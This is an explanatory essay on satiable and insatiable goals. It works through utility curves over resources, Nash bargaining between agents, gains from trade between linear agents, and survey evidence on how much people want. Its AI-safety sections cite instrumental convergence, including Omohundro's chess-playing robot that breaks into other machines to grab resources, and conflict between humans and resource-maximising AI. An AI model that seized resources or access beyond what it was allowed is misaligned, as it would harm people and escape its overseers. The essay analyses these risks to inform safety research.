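# Satiable and insatiable goals, and whether agents that hold them can share a world

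## What makes a goal satiable or insatiable?

A goal is satiable if an agent can meet it almost completely with a small share of the available resources, after which more resources add little or no value. It is insatiable if more resources still add appreciable value however much of the available stock the agent already holds. Resources are anything the agent can turn into what it values, such as matter, energy, territory, computing power or money. Economists study satiation in consumers, and writers on advanced AI took up the idea because it bears on whether agents that want different things can live side by side or must fight over everything within reach.

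Suppose one agent wants a comfortable home and another wants as many paperclips as possible. Each has a planet to itself and could now get a second. The home agent already has its house, a garden, fuel for the winter and plenty of unused land, so a second planet adds almost nothing. It might accept one as a gift, and it would trade one away for a small favour. The paperclip agent would get twice the iron and so about twice the clips, which makes the second planet as valuable to it as the first, and a tenth would be just as valuable.

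### Utility over resources

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses a version, u(r), that measures how good an outcome the agent could attain with the quantity of resources r that it controls. So u(r) depends on both what the agent values and what it is able to do. If houses come to take fewer resources to build, the home agent's curve changes even though its preferences stay the same.

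The essay also gives a simple reason to expect most such curves to flatten. An agent with limited resources puts them to their best uses first. Once those uses run out, it puts additional resources to slightly less valuable ones.

When every outcome is certain, though, the numbers carry very little information. An agent with u = r and an agent with u = ln r both prefer more to less, so they make the same choices between sure amounts, but they can choose differently between gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU = p₁u(r₁) + p₂u(r₂) + … An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the largest sum. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average amount, and the essay treats this as the definition of a curve that bends downward.

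Four functions cover most of what follows.

- **u = min(r/R, 1)**, the capped function. Utility rises in a straight line until the agent holds R units and then stops dead. The home agent is roughly like this.
- **u = 1 − e^(−αr)**. Utility climbs quickly and then levels off towards 1 without ever arriving. The constant α sets how quickly. Economists call this shape constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because an agent that has it takes the same attitude to a given gamble whatever its wealth, and some researchers propose it as a target for training AI systems.
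- **u = ln r**, the logarithm, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount.
- **u = r**, the linear function. Each unit is worth as much as the last. This is the paperclip agent.

The table below shows what each agent gains when its holding doubles from 100 units to 200, with R = 50 and α = 0.05. It also compares, for each agent, 100 units for certain with a fair coin toss between 50 and 200, which averages 125.

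| Function | Gain from 100 to 200 | Utility of a sure 100 | Expected utility of the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(r/50, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| 1 − e^(−0.05r) | about 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.959 | the sure 100 |
| ln r | 0.69 | 4.61 | 4.61 | indifferent |
| r | 100 | 100 | 125 | the toss |

Two of the agents are indifferent to taking the toss, for different reasons. The capped agent has enough whichever way the coin lands. The logarithmic agent cares a good deal how it lands, but it would lose exactly as much utility from halving its holding as it would gain from doubling it. The linear agent considers only its average holding, which the toss raises, so it accepts. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* calls an AI of this kind risk-neutral.

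The column of gains can be used to compare amounts for one agent, but not to compare agents, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying an agent's whole function by a thousand changes none of its choices. The column therefore doesn't show that the linear agent wants the second hundred units over a hundred times as much as the logarithmic agent does. For the linear agent, the second hundred units add as much utility as the first hundred. For the CARA agent they add less than 1% as much, and for the capped agent they add nothing. The logarithm has no finite value at zero, so the logarithmic agent has to start with some amount. If it starts with one unit, reaching 100 adds 4.61 to its utility, and the next hundred units add about 15% of that.

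A utility function can also bend upward, so that each unit is worth more than the one before. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an agent whose utility doubles with every unit it gains. Such an agent would rather toss a coin for 3 units or nothing than take 2 units for certain, because the toss has an average utility of (8 + 1)/2, or 4.5, while the certain 2 units have a utility of 4. It prefers the toss even though the toss averages only 1.5 units. In the essay's story, the agent owns all of Earth except one townhouse, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy everything. It attacks the house anyway, with a one in eighty billion chance of success. Readers of the essay replied that agents like this would nearly always have gambled themselves into ruin long before they held a planet, which seems a good reason to expect few powerful ones. The linear agent has a milder form of the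 same weakness. It turns down any bet that lowers its average holding, but it will stake everything on one that raises it, and a long enough run of all-or-nothing bets would almost surely ruin it too. It is still the more useful case to think about, because it has no appetite for risk as such.

### Diminishing value, a ceiling and full satiation

Discussions of satiable goals often run together three properties that the four functions keep apart.

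Diminishing marginal utility means that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The logarithm and the CARA function have it everywhere. The capped function has it in a crude form, because each of the first fifty units is worth 0.02 and any unit after that is worth nothing.

An agent's utility is bounded if there is a fixed ceiling that no quantity of resources can raise it above. The capped and CARA functions both have a ceiling of 1, but the logarithm has none. Each doubling of resources adds another 0.69, whether from 100 to 200 or from a trillion to two trillion, and a holding of e^M units reaches any utility level M. Gains must eventually shrink if there is a ceiling, but they can also shrink without one. Mistaking diminishing returns for a ceiling is the confusion that matters most in practice, because it suggests that the agent will be content at some point, which is false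 for a logarithmic agent.

Full satiation is even stricter. It requires that at some finite holding the agent has no use for more, and of the four functions only the capped one meets this condition. At 200 units, the rest of the universe would add less than 0.00005 to the CARA agent's utility, but that gain is still positive. If the rest of the universe were free and safe to take, the CARA agent would take it, while the capped agent would have no reason to.

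None of these properties alone determines whether a goal is satiable in the sense that matters for sharing a world, because that also depends on how much there is to share. If two capped agents with R = 50 share a world of 40 units, neither can reach its cap. Each values every additional unit as much as the last, so they have exactly as much to fight over as two paperclip agents would. In a world of 4,000 units, the same two agents can both reach their caps and leave 97.5% of the units unused.

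Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give every living person an income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. They calculate that world output would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, about six doublings. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, and the incomes alone would have cost nearly four times that. A good income for everybody therefore competes with every other use of money in the 2017 economy, but takes only a small share of output in the imagined one. The paper refers to values with diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets", which leaves open what happens outside those brackets.

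Logarithmic utility is hard to classify as satiable or insatiable. The same paper estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Suppose that 10²⁰ stars are available and an agent with u = ln r starts with one. Getting all of them would raise its utility from 0 to about 46. It would be halfway there with ten billion stars, which is one ten-billionth of the stock, and 90% of the way with 1% of the stock, so it looks satiable. But the last 99% of the stars would still add as much utility as going from one star to a hundred, and however many stars it held, a hundredfold increase would in principle add that much again.

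Gambles give a better idea of how much it minds. Suppose the logarithmic agent holds 1% of the stars and can bet them, ending up with either all the stars or just one. It needs a 90% chance of winning to accept, while a linear agent in the same position accepts at anything over about 1%. Whether the logarithmic agent counts as satiable depends on how strictly one takes "nearly zero", but it behaves much more like the home agent than the paperclip agent, at least when it already has something to lose and the odds are not very good.

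### Wanting resources as a means

So far the curves have measured what resources are worth when an agent spends them on its goal. Agents also want resources because having them makes success more likely, and this holds for nearly any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Acquiring resources is an obvious candidate, since more energy and matter let an agent think for longer, keep spares, repair damage and hold off rivals, whatever its final goal. Omohundro (2008), in the paper that started this line of argument, argued that without special precautions a robot built to play chess would break into other machines and try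 to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can do things for purely instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do them.

The claim has exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also uses decision theory to argue that if an agent's desires are picked at random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote resource acquisition. The strength of his argument depends on the choices in his models. Agents are supposed to stockpile resources because it leaves them better placed later, so a fair test needs options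 that work the same way, and critics of the draft say his models have none. Picking desires at random is also an odd assumption, since people build AI systems to do particular things.

Even if the thesis is entirely true, it implies only that an agent has *some* reason to acquire resources, not how much it has reason to acquire. An agent with a satiable final goal may therefore still want a lot of resources as means to that goal. The home agent, for example, may want a spare boiler and a good fence to secure its comfort, and perhaps a second planet as a backup for the first.

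### The economists' versions

In consumer theory, a bliss point is the consumption a person would choose if money were no constraint. Consuming more than that makes them less satisfied. The capped function differs because surplus units don't make the agent worse off, but the difference disappears if an agent with a bliss point can leave the surplus unused.

The opposite assumption is local nonsatiation. Preferences have this property if, for every bundle of goods x and every distance ε > 0, there is some bundle within ε of x that the consumer strictly prefers. This requires only that some small change is always an improvement, not that more of every good is better. For a single resource r, the linear, logarithmic and CARA functions all satisfy it, while the capped function violates it once r reaches R. The economic distinction therefore differs from the one that matters for coexistence, because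 it puts the CARA agent, which has almost nothing left to gain at 200 units, in the same class as the paperclip maximiser.

Economists need the assumption because some standard results fail without it. One is Walras's law, under which consumers spend their whole budget. Another is the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market ends in an allocation where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This theorem can fail when an agent is satiated. Suppose the home agent holds 100 units but has no use for more than 50, and the paperclip agent holds 20. The home agent wants nothing the paperclip agent could offer, so it has no reason to sell, and 50 units go unused that would have made the paperclip agent better off without making the home agent worse off. This is a problem for the theorem, but it is hopeful for two agents trying to share a world, since one of them can give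 up half of what it has and be no worse off.

### Where "resource-satiable" comes from

The word AI writers use for this came from the group around Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. An early form of the idea appears in Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which asks when an AI would choose aggression over cooperation. Shulman suggested that if robustly safe systems proved infeasible, people might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources they could satiate with relatively little.

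The term was in use by December 2014, when *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) applied it to both AI goals and human values, citing Shulman's manuscript for the point about human values. The paper proposes a fallback for programmers who cannot specify what humans want. Alongside its main goal, the AI gets a wish for some small object, a "cookie", that superintelligences elsewhere in the universe could build. They could then offer to build it in return for influence over the AI, and some of them might use that influence kindly. The trade would be acausal, meaning that the parties never communicate and each acts on what it predicts the other would do. The wish is designed to be satiable so that others can fulfil it with very few resources.

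Bostrom argues that humans could benefit from the deal even if the AI's main goal has gone wrong and it wants paperclips. He supposes that the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies and has utility U₁(1 + 0.1·U₂), where U₁ measures paperclips and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. He estimates that it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1% of the weight, which leaves a thousand galaxies for human benefit. The 10⁹ figure looks like a slip, because raising U₂ by one percentage point multiplies utility by 1.001, which is worth 10⁸ galaxies and leaves a hundred for human benefit. This hardly affects the argument if human values are highly resource-satiable, as Bostrom thinks some of them are, because a hundred galaxies would then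 satisfy them about as well as a thousand.

The vocabulary is still in use. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "resource-satiable values" to define epsilon-magnanimity, the condition that a rich future actually satisfies such values with a tiny share of its resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses "satiating" to mean satisfying unintended preferences that an AI picks up in training and that its developers could meet while giving up little.

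According to Bostrom's 2014 paper, some human values are also not resource-satiable. These are the values of aggregative consequentialist theories, which judge the world by the sum of the good in it. His example is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts happiness. It is not resource-satiable because one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten already exist or ten billion. If each happy mind takes a fixed amount of matter and energy to make and run, the utilitarian's utility curve over resources is u = r, the same as the paperclip agent's.

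## Why do goals linear in resources leave little room for others?

The utilitarian and the paperclip agent could each use anything the other holds. An agent with a satiable goal is easier to share with. To see how much easier, suppose two agents have 100 units of resources to divide, and each cares only about what it can do with its own share.

### Three pairings

Suppose two satiable agents share 100 units of resources. One needs 10 units, the other needs 20, and neither has any use for more. Meeting both needs leaves 70 units over. The first agent could get anywhere from 10 to 80 units, with the rest going to the second, and both would be completely satisfied, so they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

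Conflict begins only when the agents' needs add up to more than the stock. If the two agents needed 60 and 70 of the 100 units, they would be 30 units short. They would dispute only 30 units, because the first agent has no use for 40 and the second has no use for another 30.

If the agent that needs 10 units shares the stock with a linear agent and they divide it 10/90, the satiable agent reaches 100% of its maximum and the linear agent reaches 90% of its own.

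Two agents with linear goals can't do nearly as well. A 60/40 split of the resources gives them 60% and 40% of their maxima, and a 50/50 split gives them half each. The two percentages add up to 100 however they divide the resources, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

The difference comes from how much utility an agent loses when it gives away part of its resources. A satiated agent loses little or nothing as long as what remains still covers its need. A linear agent loses utility in proportion to the share it gives away, so giving away 10% lowers its utility by 10%, whether it holds 100 units or every star it can reach.

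Among the curves in between, a well-supplied CARA agent could give away half its holding and lose almost no utility. A logarithmic agent always loses 0.69 units of utility by giving up half, but if it started with one unit of resources and now holds 10²⁰, that is only 1.5% of the utility it has gained. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden takes an estimate that the universe could support 10⁵⁴ lives and imagines a billion AIs with roughly logarithmic utility. If they divided a millionth of the universe, each would have enough for 10³⁹ lives, and if they divided a tenth, enough for 10⁴⁴. The first step covers 39 powers of ten and the second only five more, so getting the millionth matters about eight times as much to them as going from there to a tenth.

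Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists diminishing returns to resources, rather than linear or increasing ones, among the traits that would make an AI better to share a world with. The developer's conduct also matters. Redwood Research points out that a developer who needlessly refuses an AI something easy to provide turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The developer gains almost nothing by refusing, while the AI may lose most of what it wanted.

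A linear agent also loses little by making a small gift, since giving away a millionth of its holding lowers its utility by only a millionth. But even the smallest gift lowers its utility, so the agent needs some reason to give.

### What division would they agree on?

The 10/90 division is possible, but so is 50/50 or 5/95. To say which one two bargainers would reach, economists often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they failed to agree, and then picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point. If the first agent gets x units out of 100 and the disagreement values are d₁ and d₂, the quantity to maximise is

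(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(100 − x) − d₂).

Maximizing the product of the agents' utilities has an advantage over maximizing their sum. Utility has no natural unit, so rescaling one agent's utility function shouldn't change the outcome. Rescaling can change which division has the largest sum, but not which has the largest product. The problem with the sum is especially bad for two linear agents, because the sum is largest when the entire stock goes to whichever agent gets more utility from each unit.

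The first case is the mixed pair, assuming that both agents get zero if they fail to agree. The satiable agent has u₁ = min(x/10, 1) and the linear agent has u₂ = (100 − x)/100. Up to x = 10, the product u₁u₂ is x(100 − x)/1000, which rises with x because its slope, (100 − 2x)/1000, is positive. Beyond x = 10, the satiable agent gains nothing more, so the product is (100 − x)/100, which falls as x increases. The product therefore peaks at 0.9 when x = 10, which gives the satiable agent 10 and the linear agent 90.

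For two linear agents, the product is x(100 − x)/10,000. It peaks at x = 50, where its slope is zero, which gives the 50/50 division and a product of 0.25. The same calculation shows that a satiable agent facing a linear one gets what it needs, up to 50 units.

Nash's solution doesn't especially favor agents with diminishing returns. A logarithmic agent with one unit to fall back on would get about 24 of the 100 units, and the linear agent would get the other 76, because the logarithmic agent cares little about its later units and gives them up easily. It would do better if it could pass itself off as linear. The agent that needs 10 units has no such reason to pretend, since it already gets everything it wants.

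These results depend heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the linear agent could secure 80 units without any agreement, while the other party would get nothing. If the other party is also linear, it would get 10 units instead of 50, because x(20 − x) peaks at x = 10. A satiable agent in the same position would still get the 10 units it needs. It starts to lose only when the stronger party's fallback rises above 80. It gets half of what it needs when the fallback is 90, and nothing when the fallback is 100.

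*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies bargains of this kind between humans, whose payoff follows the CARA curve, and an AI whose goal is linear in resources. The easy 10/90 division assumed that the linear agent would lose something if bargaining failed. If the AI would lose nothing, doesn't care about humans and needs nothing from them, every unit it cedes reduces its output and no agreement can make it better off.

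The mixed pair can also gain when they don't know how much there is to divide. Suppose the stock is equally likely to be 20 units or 180, and the satiable agent has a claim to a tenth of it. It will get 2 units or 18, so its expected utility is 0.6. If it exchanges its claim for a fixed 10 units, its utility is 1. The linear agent is left with 10 units or 170 instead of 18 or 162. Both pairs of numbers average 90, so it is indifferent to the exchange, which in effect insures the satiable agent. Two linear agents would gain nothing from the same exchange.

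### Does growth make rivalry weaker?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of vast growth in resources could weaken rivalry even between parties whose wants have no limit. He considers two actors who each hold half of a stock and value resources logarithmically.

While the stock is fixed, the actors' interests are directly opposed. If it grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still does much better by taking most of it. An actor that keeps half of the larger stock gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41, while one that takes 90% of it gains 0.99. If the stock grows a thousandfold, keeping half adds 6.9, and seizing the other half adds only another 0.69. Most of each actor's possible gain then comes from getting a decent share at all, so it has much to lose by provoking opposition to get the last tenth of that gain.

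The same growth does far less to make linear actors willing to share. If the stock goes from 100 units to 100,000, an actor that keeps half goes from 50 units to 50,000, but seizing the other half would gain it another 50,000. However large the stock grows, the rival's half is worth as much to the actor as its own. Mohseni makes a related point that growth lets an AI satisfy humans with a smaller share of resources, but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so.

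Even in the logarithmic case, seizing the other half of the resources is worth 0.69 both before and after the growth. Growth makes that gain small only relative to what the actor stands to gain peacefully. As Drexler acknowledges, this comparison requires the actor to treat the whole expansion as a single choice. If the thousandfold growth came as ten successive doublings, sharing would add 0.69 at each doubling, and seizing the other half would add another 0.69. At the 3.5% a year that he gives as typical of the world economy, seizing the other half would be worth about twenty years of growth.

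Drexler suggests that people are less greedy than the logarithm implies. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000 instead. The same person would probably care much less whether a windfall was $100 million a year or $200 million, though both doublings add the same amount to the logarithm. He also notes that some desires are satiable and that many people can use the same information at once. Wanting status or power over others is a harder problem, because more matter and energy don't let more people rank first.

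His argument takes the growth as given, but parties may have to cooperate to bring it about. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, model people who can either help enlarge a collective pie or compete for a larger share of it, when both the pie and the shares can change only gradually. In their model, growth eventually stops and the parties then fight over shares forever. Because this result concerns gradual growth, it doesn't refute an argument about one enormous step, but it does suggest that the order of events matters a lot.

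### Are two linear agents always in a zero-sum conflict?

Finnveden starts his discussion of long-term trade with a case where humans form one unified coalition, AIs form another, and both value resources linearly with no discount for time. He says they would be in a zero-sum game with nothing to trade, except possibly efforts to reduce risks that would destroy both sides.

Strictly, a game is zero-sum only if the parties' interests are opposed over gambles as well as over sure divisions. Two logarithmic agents dividing a fixed 100 units are therefore not in a zero-sum game. They rank sure divisions in opposite orders, but both prefer 50/50 to a coin toss between 90/10 and 10/90, because the even split gives each a utility of 3.91 and the toss gives each an expected utility of 3.40. Two linear agents don't share this preference, because the toss gives each of them the same average holding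 as the even split.

The baseline describes well two linear agents dividing one fixed resource that each will spend on something worthless to the other. But an agent can value resources linearly even if some of these conditions don't hold. One agent's spending may benefit the other, there may be several kinds of resource, and the agents may be able to increase the total or protect it. Two linear agents therefore have at least seven ways to gain from each other.

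Three of the seven seem likely to fade by technological maturity, the stage at which agents have found nearly every useful technology that physics allows.

Almost any agent can use knowledge such as mathematics, science and a better picture of the universe. If two agents would each use 6 units of resources on the same experiment, they could instead run it once, contribute 3 units each and copy the results. Mature agents would already have acquired most of this knowledge, but some simulations of how things might have gone in other worlds take so many resources that they could still be worth sharing.

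Comparative advantage lets two agents gain from trade even if their goals are linear in resources. Suppose a probe needs one hull and one engine. In a day, one agent can make six parts of either kind, while the other can make four hulls or one engine. Working alone, the first builds 3 probes a day and the second builds 0.8. If the slower agent makes only hulls and the faster one makes five engines and a hull, they build 5 between them, which leaves 1.2 extra probes to share. Most trade between people already works like this. The amounts are usually so small that each side's utility is roughly linear over them, and both sides still gain. But the agents must differ in what they are relatively good at. That difference could disappear once each has the best methods for making everything, and it is doubtful that it would ever protect a party that was enormously weaker at everything.

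Two linear agents that disagree about the facts can both expect to gain from a bet. Suppose one is 80% sure that a distant region is empty and the other thinks the chance is only 30%. If they bet 10 units at even odds, the first expects to gain 6 and the second expects to gain 4. The bet creates no resources, so one of them will lose what the other wins. Mature agents with the same evidence would probably disagree less. Betting also does little to help agents live side by side, because linear agents will stake everything on a bet they like, which would leave one of them with nothing.

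The other four depend less on ignorance or immature technology, and some of them could last indefinitely.

### Protection and shared values

The simplest lasting gain comes from **security**, which is the exception Finnveden allows. Suppose each of two agents holds 50 units and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy everything. Each agent then loses 0.5 units on average. If preventing the disaster takes 0.6 units, neither agent gains by doing it alone, but if each contributes 0.3 units, both end up 0.2 units better off on average. The danger might be a hostile civilisation, a natural catastrophe or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Such dangers may remain at technological maturity, although by then agents may have spent the few resources needed to make some of them negligible.

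**Shared values** could matter far more. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants happy minds, and both also want beautiful landscapes. One unit of resources makes one unit of any of the three. Each agent values a unit of its own good at 1 and a unit of landscape at 0.6, no matter where the landscape is or who made it. Both agents' utilities are linear, and each agent holds 50 units of resources. The table below gives the paperclip agent's utility first, then the other agent's.

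| | Other agent makes happy minds | Other agent makes landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent makes paperclips** | 50, 50 | 80, 30 |
| **Paperclip agent makes landscapes** | 30, 80 | 60, 60 |

If two agents with equal resources each follow their own preference, each gets 50 units of value. If both make landscapes instead, they share 100 units of landscape, which each agent values at 60. Their goals are still linear, but the game is no longer zero-sum. With two equal parties, this works only if each values a unit of the shared good more than half as much as a unit of its own preferred good. With n equal parties, the threshold falls to 1/n, so the gains can be very large in a large group.

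Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everybody cares about, so without coordination they would all simulate themselves. If they all switched to the shared good, each would gain a thousandfold, because they would benefit from a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much.

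In a second example from the same piece, which adds some satiable wants, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. The value of basic comforts rises with the square root of spending, while the value of self-simulations and the shared good rises linearly. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on comforts and the rest on self-simulations. If they coordinate, everyone moves a dollar to the shared good whenever one person does, so it receives $10 billion. Each person then spends only $100 on comforts, nothing on self-simulations and $9,900 on the shared good. Once a linear want offers the best return, all the remaining money goes to it, so a slight common interest can redirect nearly all spending.

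In the table, the paperclip agent does better by making paperclips whatever the other agent does. If it persuades the other agent to make landscapes and then goes back to making paperclips, it gets 80. Two agents that can watch each other might solve this problem with a binding agreement, but Forethought thinks it is surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract among many people. If the contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one refusal is enough to sink it. If it needs only 90% of the signatures, each person has a reason to hold out and hope that enough others sign. People might even change their own values so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore leans towards governments that can tax.

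This source of gain would remain at technological maturity, because it depends on what the agents value and not on what they have yet to discover. It requires their values to overlap partly, since agents with identical values would have no need to trade and agents with no values in common would have no shared good to contribute to.

### Near and distant resources, and the last trade

Agents can be linear in every resource and still disagree about what each kind of resource is worth. Suppose two agents each own 50 nearby galaxies and 50 distant ones. One is impatient and values a distant galaxy at a quarter of a nearby one, because it takes so long to reach. The other is patient and values them all equally. If a nearby galaxy counts as 1, the impatient agent's holding is worth 62.5 to it and the patient agent's is worth 100.

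If the impatient agent trades all 50 of its distant galaxies for 30 nearby ones, it ends up with 80 nearby galaxies, worth 80 to it. The patient agent ends up with 20 nearby and 100 distant galaxies, worth 120 to it. Both gain, even though both utility functions are linear and the total number of galaxies hasn't changed.

Technological maturity wouldn't remove the reason for this trade, because some galaxies could still be far away and one agent could still be impatient. But the agents can make the trade only once, because afterward the impatient agent has no distant galaxies left to offer, and any further transfer of nearby ones would help one agent and hurt the other.

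The last possibility is **a product that serves both goals**. Perhaps someone could build paperclips out of computing material that runs happy minds. If these hybrids were 60% as good as a specialised product for each purpose, turning all 100 units into them would give each agent the equivalent of 60 units instead of 50. As with the landscapes, a hybrid has to be more than half as good as each specialised product, but hybrids don't scale in the same way. Forethought notes that even a nearly perfect hybrid can only double what two linear traders get, and that a hundredfold gain would need something nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once. Even serving two goals looks hard, because dropping the requirement that a happy mind be shaped like a paperclip would probably more than double the happiness the same material could produce. In that case, the agents would do better making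 separate products. Maturity wouldn't rule hybrids out, but they would have to compete with the best specialised designs that physics allows.

So the baseline is too pessimistic for most of history but may be roughly right at the end of it. The LessWrong discussion *Is the far future inevitably zero sum* includes the suggestion that cooperation could remain beneficial until no resources remain that anyone could put to better use. It also raises the idea of agreements that cover everything until the heat death of the universe, leaving no new trades to make. Agents that kept such an agreement would still benefit from it.

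Parties who both gain from an agreement can also conflict over how to divide the gains. The essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* describes a two-phase version of Nash's bargaining theory. The parties first commit to threats about what they will do if talks fail, and then they make their demands. Both can end up better off, but choosing threats is as adversarial as a zero-sum game because the threats only determine which efficient agreement the parties reach.

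Suppose two linear agents are dividing 100 units, and their fallbacks are worth d₁ and d₂ units. The first agent gets 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so it gains as much by lowering the other's fallback as by raising its own. If both fallbacks are 20 and the first agent threatens an action that would cut its own to 16 and the other's to 10, its share rises from 50 to 53 and the other's falls to 47, even if it never carries out the threat. The agent that needs only 10 units would gain nothing by making this threat.

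## Are most human values satiable?

The agent that needs only 10 units is a good model for some human wants and a poor one for others. Human wants include personal consumption (a warm house), standing relative to others (a better house than the neighbour's), power and security (a lock that nobody can force), and concern for other people or the world at large (an end to malaria). These are worth considering separately because more wealth soon satisfies the wish for a warm house, but no amount of it can give both neighbours the better house. Researchers have studied consumption for decades but know much less about power, or about moral aims that could use up a galaxy's resources.

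### How much people say they want for themselves

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey that Bain and Renata Bongiorno ran with about 8,000 people in 33 countries. They asked people to imagine their absolutely ideal life, realistic or not, and then pick one of eight hypothetical lotteries with the same chance of winning. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The researchers used lotteries so that nobody would avoid a large sum because of the long hours or crimes it might take to get it.

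Someone with unlimited wants should have picked the top prize of $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% of people did, depending on the country. In most countries the majority picked $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority picked $1 million or less. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, very few people picked $1 billion, and a good many picked the top prize. This pattern suggests two groups, one of which has a specific amount in mind, rather than a smooth spread of appetites.

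It is odd, though, that anyone turned down $100 billion at the same odds. Even the capped agent would have been indifferent, since a winner can give the surplus away. Perhaps these people thought a huge fortune would spoil their lives, in which case $10 million is something like a bliss point. Or perhaps they were describing a life they had pictured rather than choosing between sums of money. The second explanation seems likelier, and it weakens the result, because someone who pictures a house by the sea hasn't refused vastly greater resources. The top group's answers are also hard to interpret, because the survey doesn't separate people who would be content with $200 billion from those who would never be content.

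Giving ten million dollars to each of eight billion people would take $80 quadrillion, about a thousand times world output in 2017. People who want that much compete hard with each other today, but an economy that had doubled twenty times would be about a million times larger and could easily satisfy them all.

People also want less than the maximum of things other than money. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions for their ideal levels of health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem, then repeated the study with about 6,000 people in 27 countries. The typical ideal was about 70 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. People wanted to live to 90 on average, and a magic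 pill that guaranteed eternal youth raised the median only to 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is clever but not exceptional. People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan gave lower ideals for themselves, but not for society, than people in the other five places.

The pill is the most informative item because it removes the obvious reason for not wanting a very long life. But someone who picks 120 today is choosing for a much older self, who at 119 and in perfect health might well want another ten years, and then another ten. Each extension would take more food and fuel, so a satiable want for a long life could become open-ended because she kept renewing it.

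Another approach is to ask people what they feel they are missing now. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) uses the full data from a representative survey of 11,865 Americans that ran over 16 years. Earlier researchers had used parts of the survey to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. About a third of people reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain and Bongiorno say in CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that journals have resisted the paper because economists treat insatiability as a founding principle, and that no editor or reviewer has pointed them to good evidence for it. This is only their side of the dispute. Their finding counts against the claim that everyone always wants more, but about two thirds of the sample still wanted something, and some of the others may have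 reported no unfulfilled wants because they couldn't imagine affording anything more.

### Does well-being stop rising with income?

Economists often prefer to compare how richer and poorer people rate their lives. Jebb and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, looked for a satiation point, an income beyond which these ratings stop rising. They used the Gallup World Poll, with over 1.7 million respondents, and fitted curves whose slope could change between income ranges. Worldwide, ratings stopped rising at a household income of about $95,000. Ray, in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, gives the corresponding figures as $60,000 for positive emotions such as enjoyment and $75,000 for negative ones such as worry. In some regions, people with incomes above the satiation point rated their lives lower, possibly because of the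 workload that comes with high pay.

These satiation points were higher in wealthier regions, which a fixed need for comfort wouldn't explain. How much counts as enough therefore probably depends partly on what people nearby have.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across more than 1.7 million answers, well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was nearly the same up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110).

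Killingsworth suspects that earlier studies found a plateau in people's emotions because they asked yes-or-no questions. Over 70% of the answers from even the poorest group were already at the top of the scale, which left richer people little room to report feeling better. This criticism applies to the emotional results of Jebb and colleagues but not to their $95,000 figure, which comes from a Gallup question asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Killingsworth's own sample was not representative of the population, and the correlation he found between income and how people felt was only 0.09, which means that income accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

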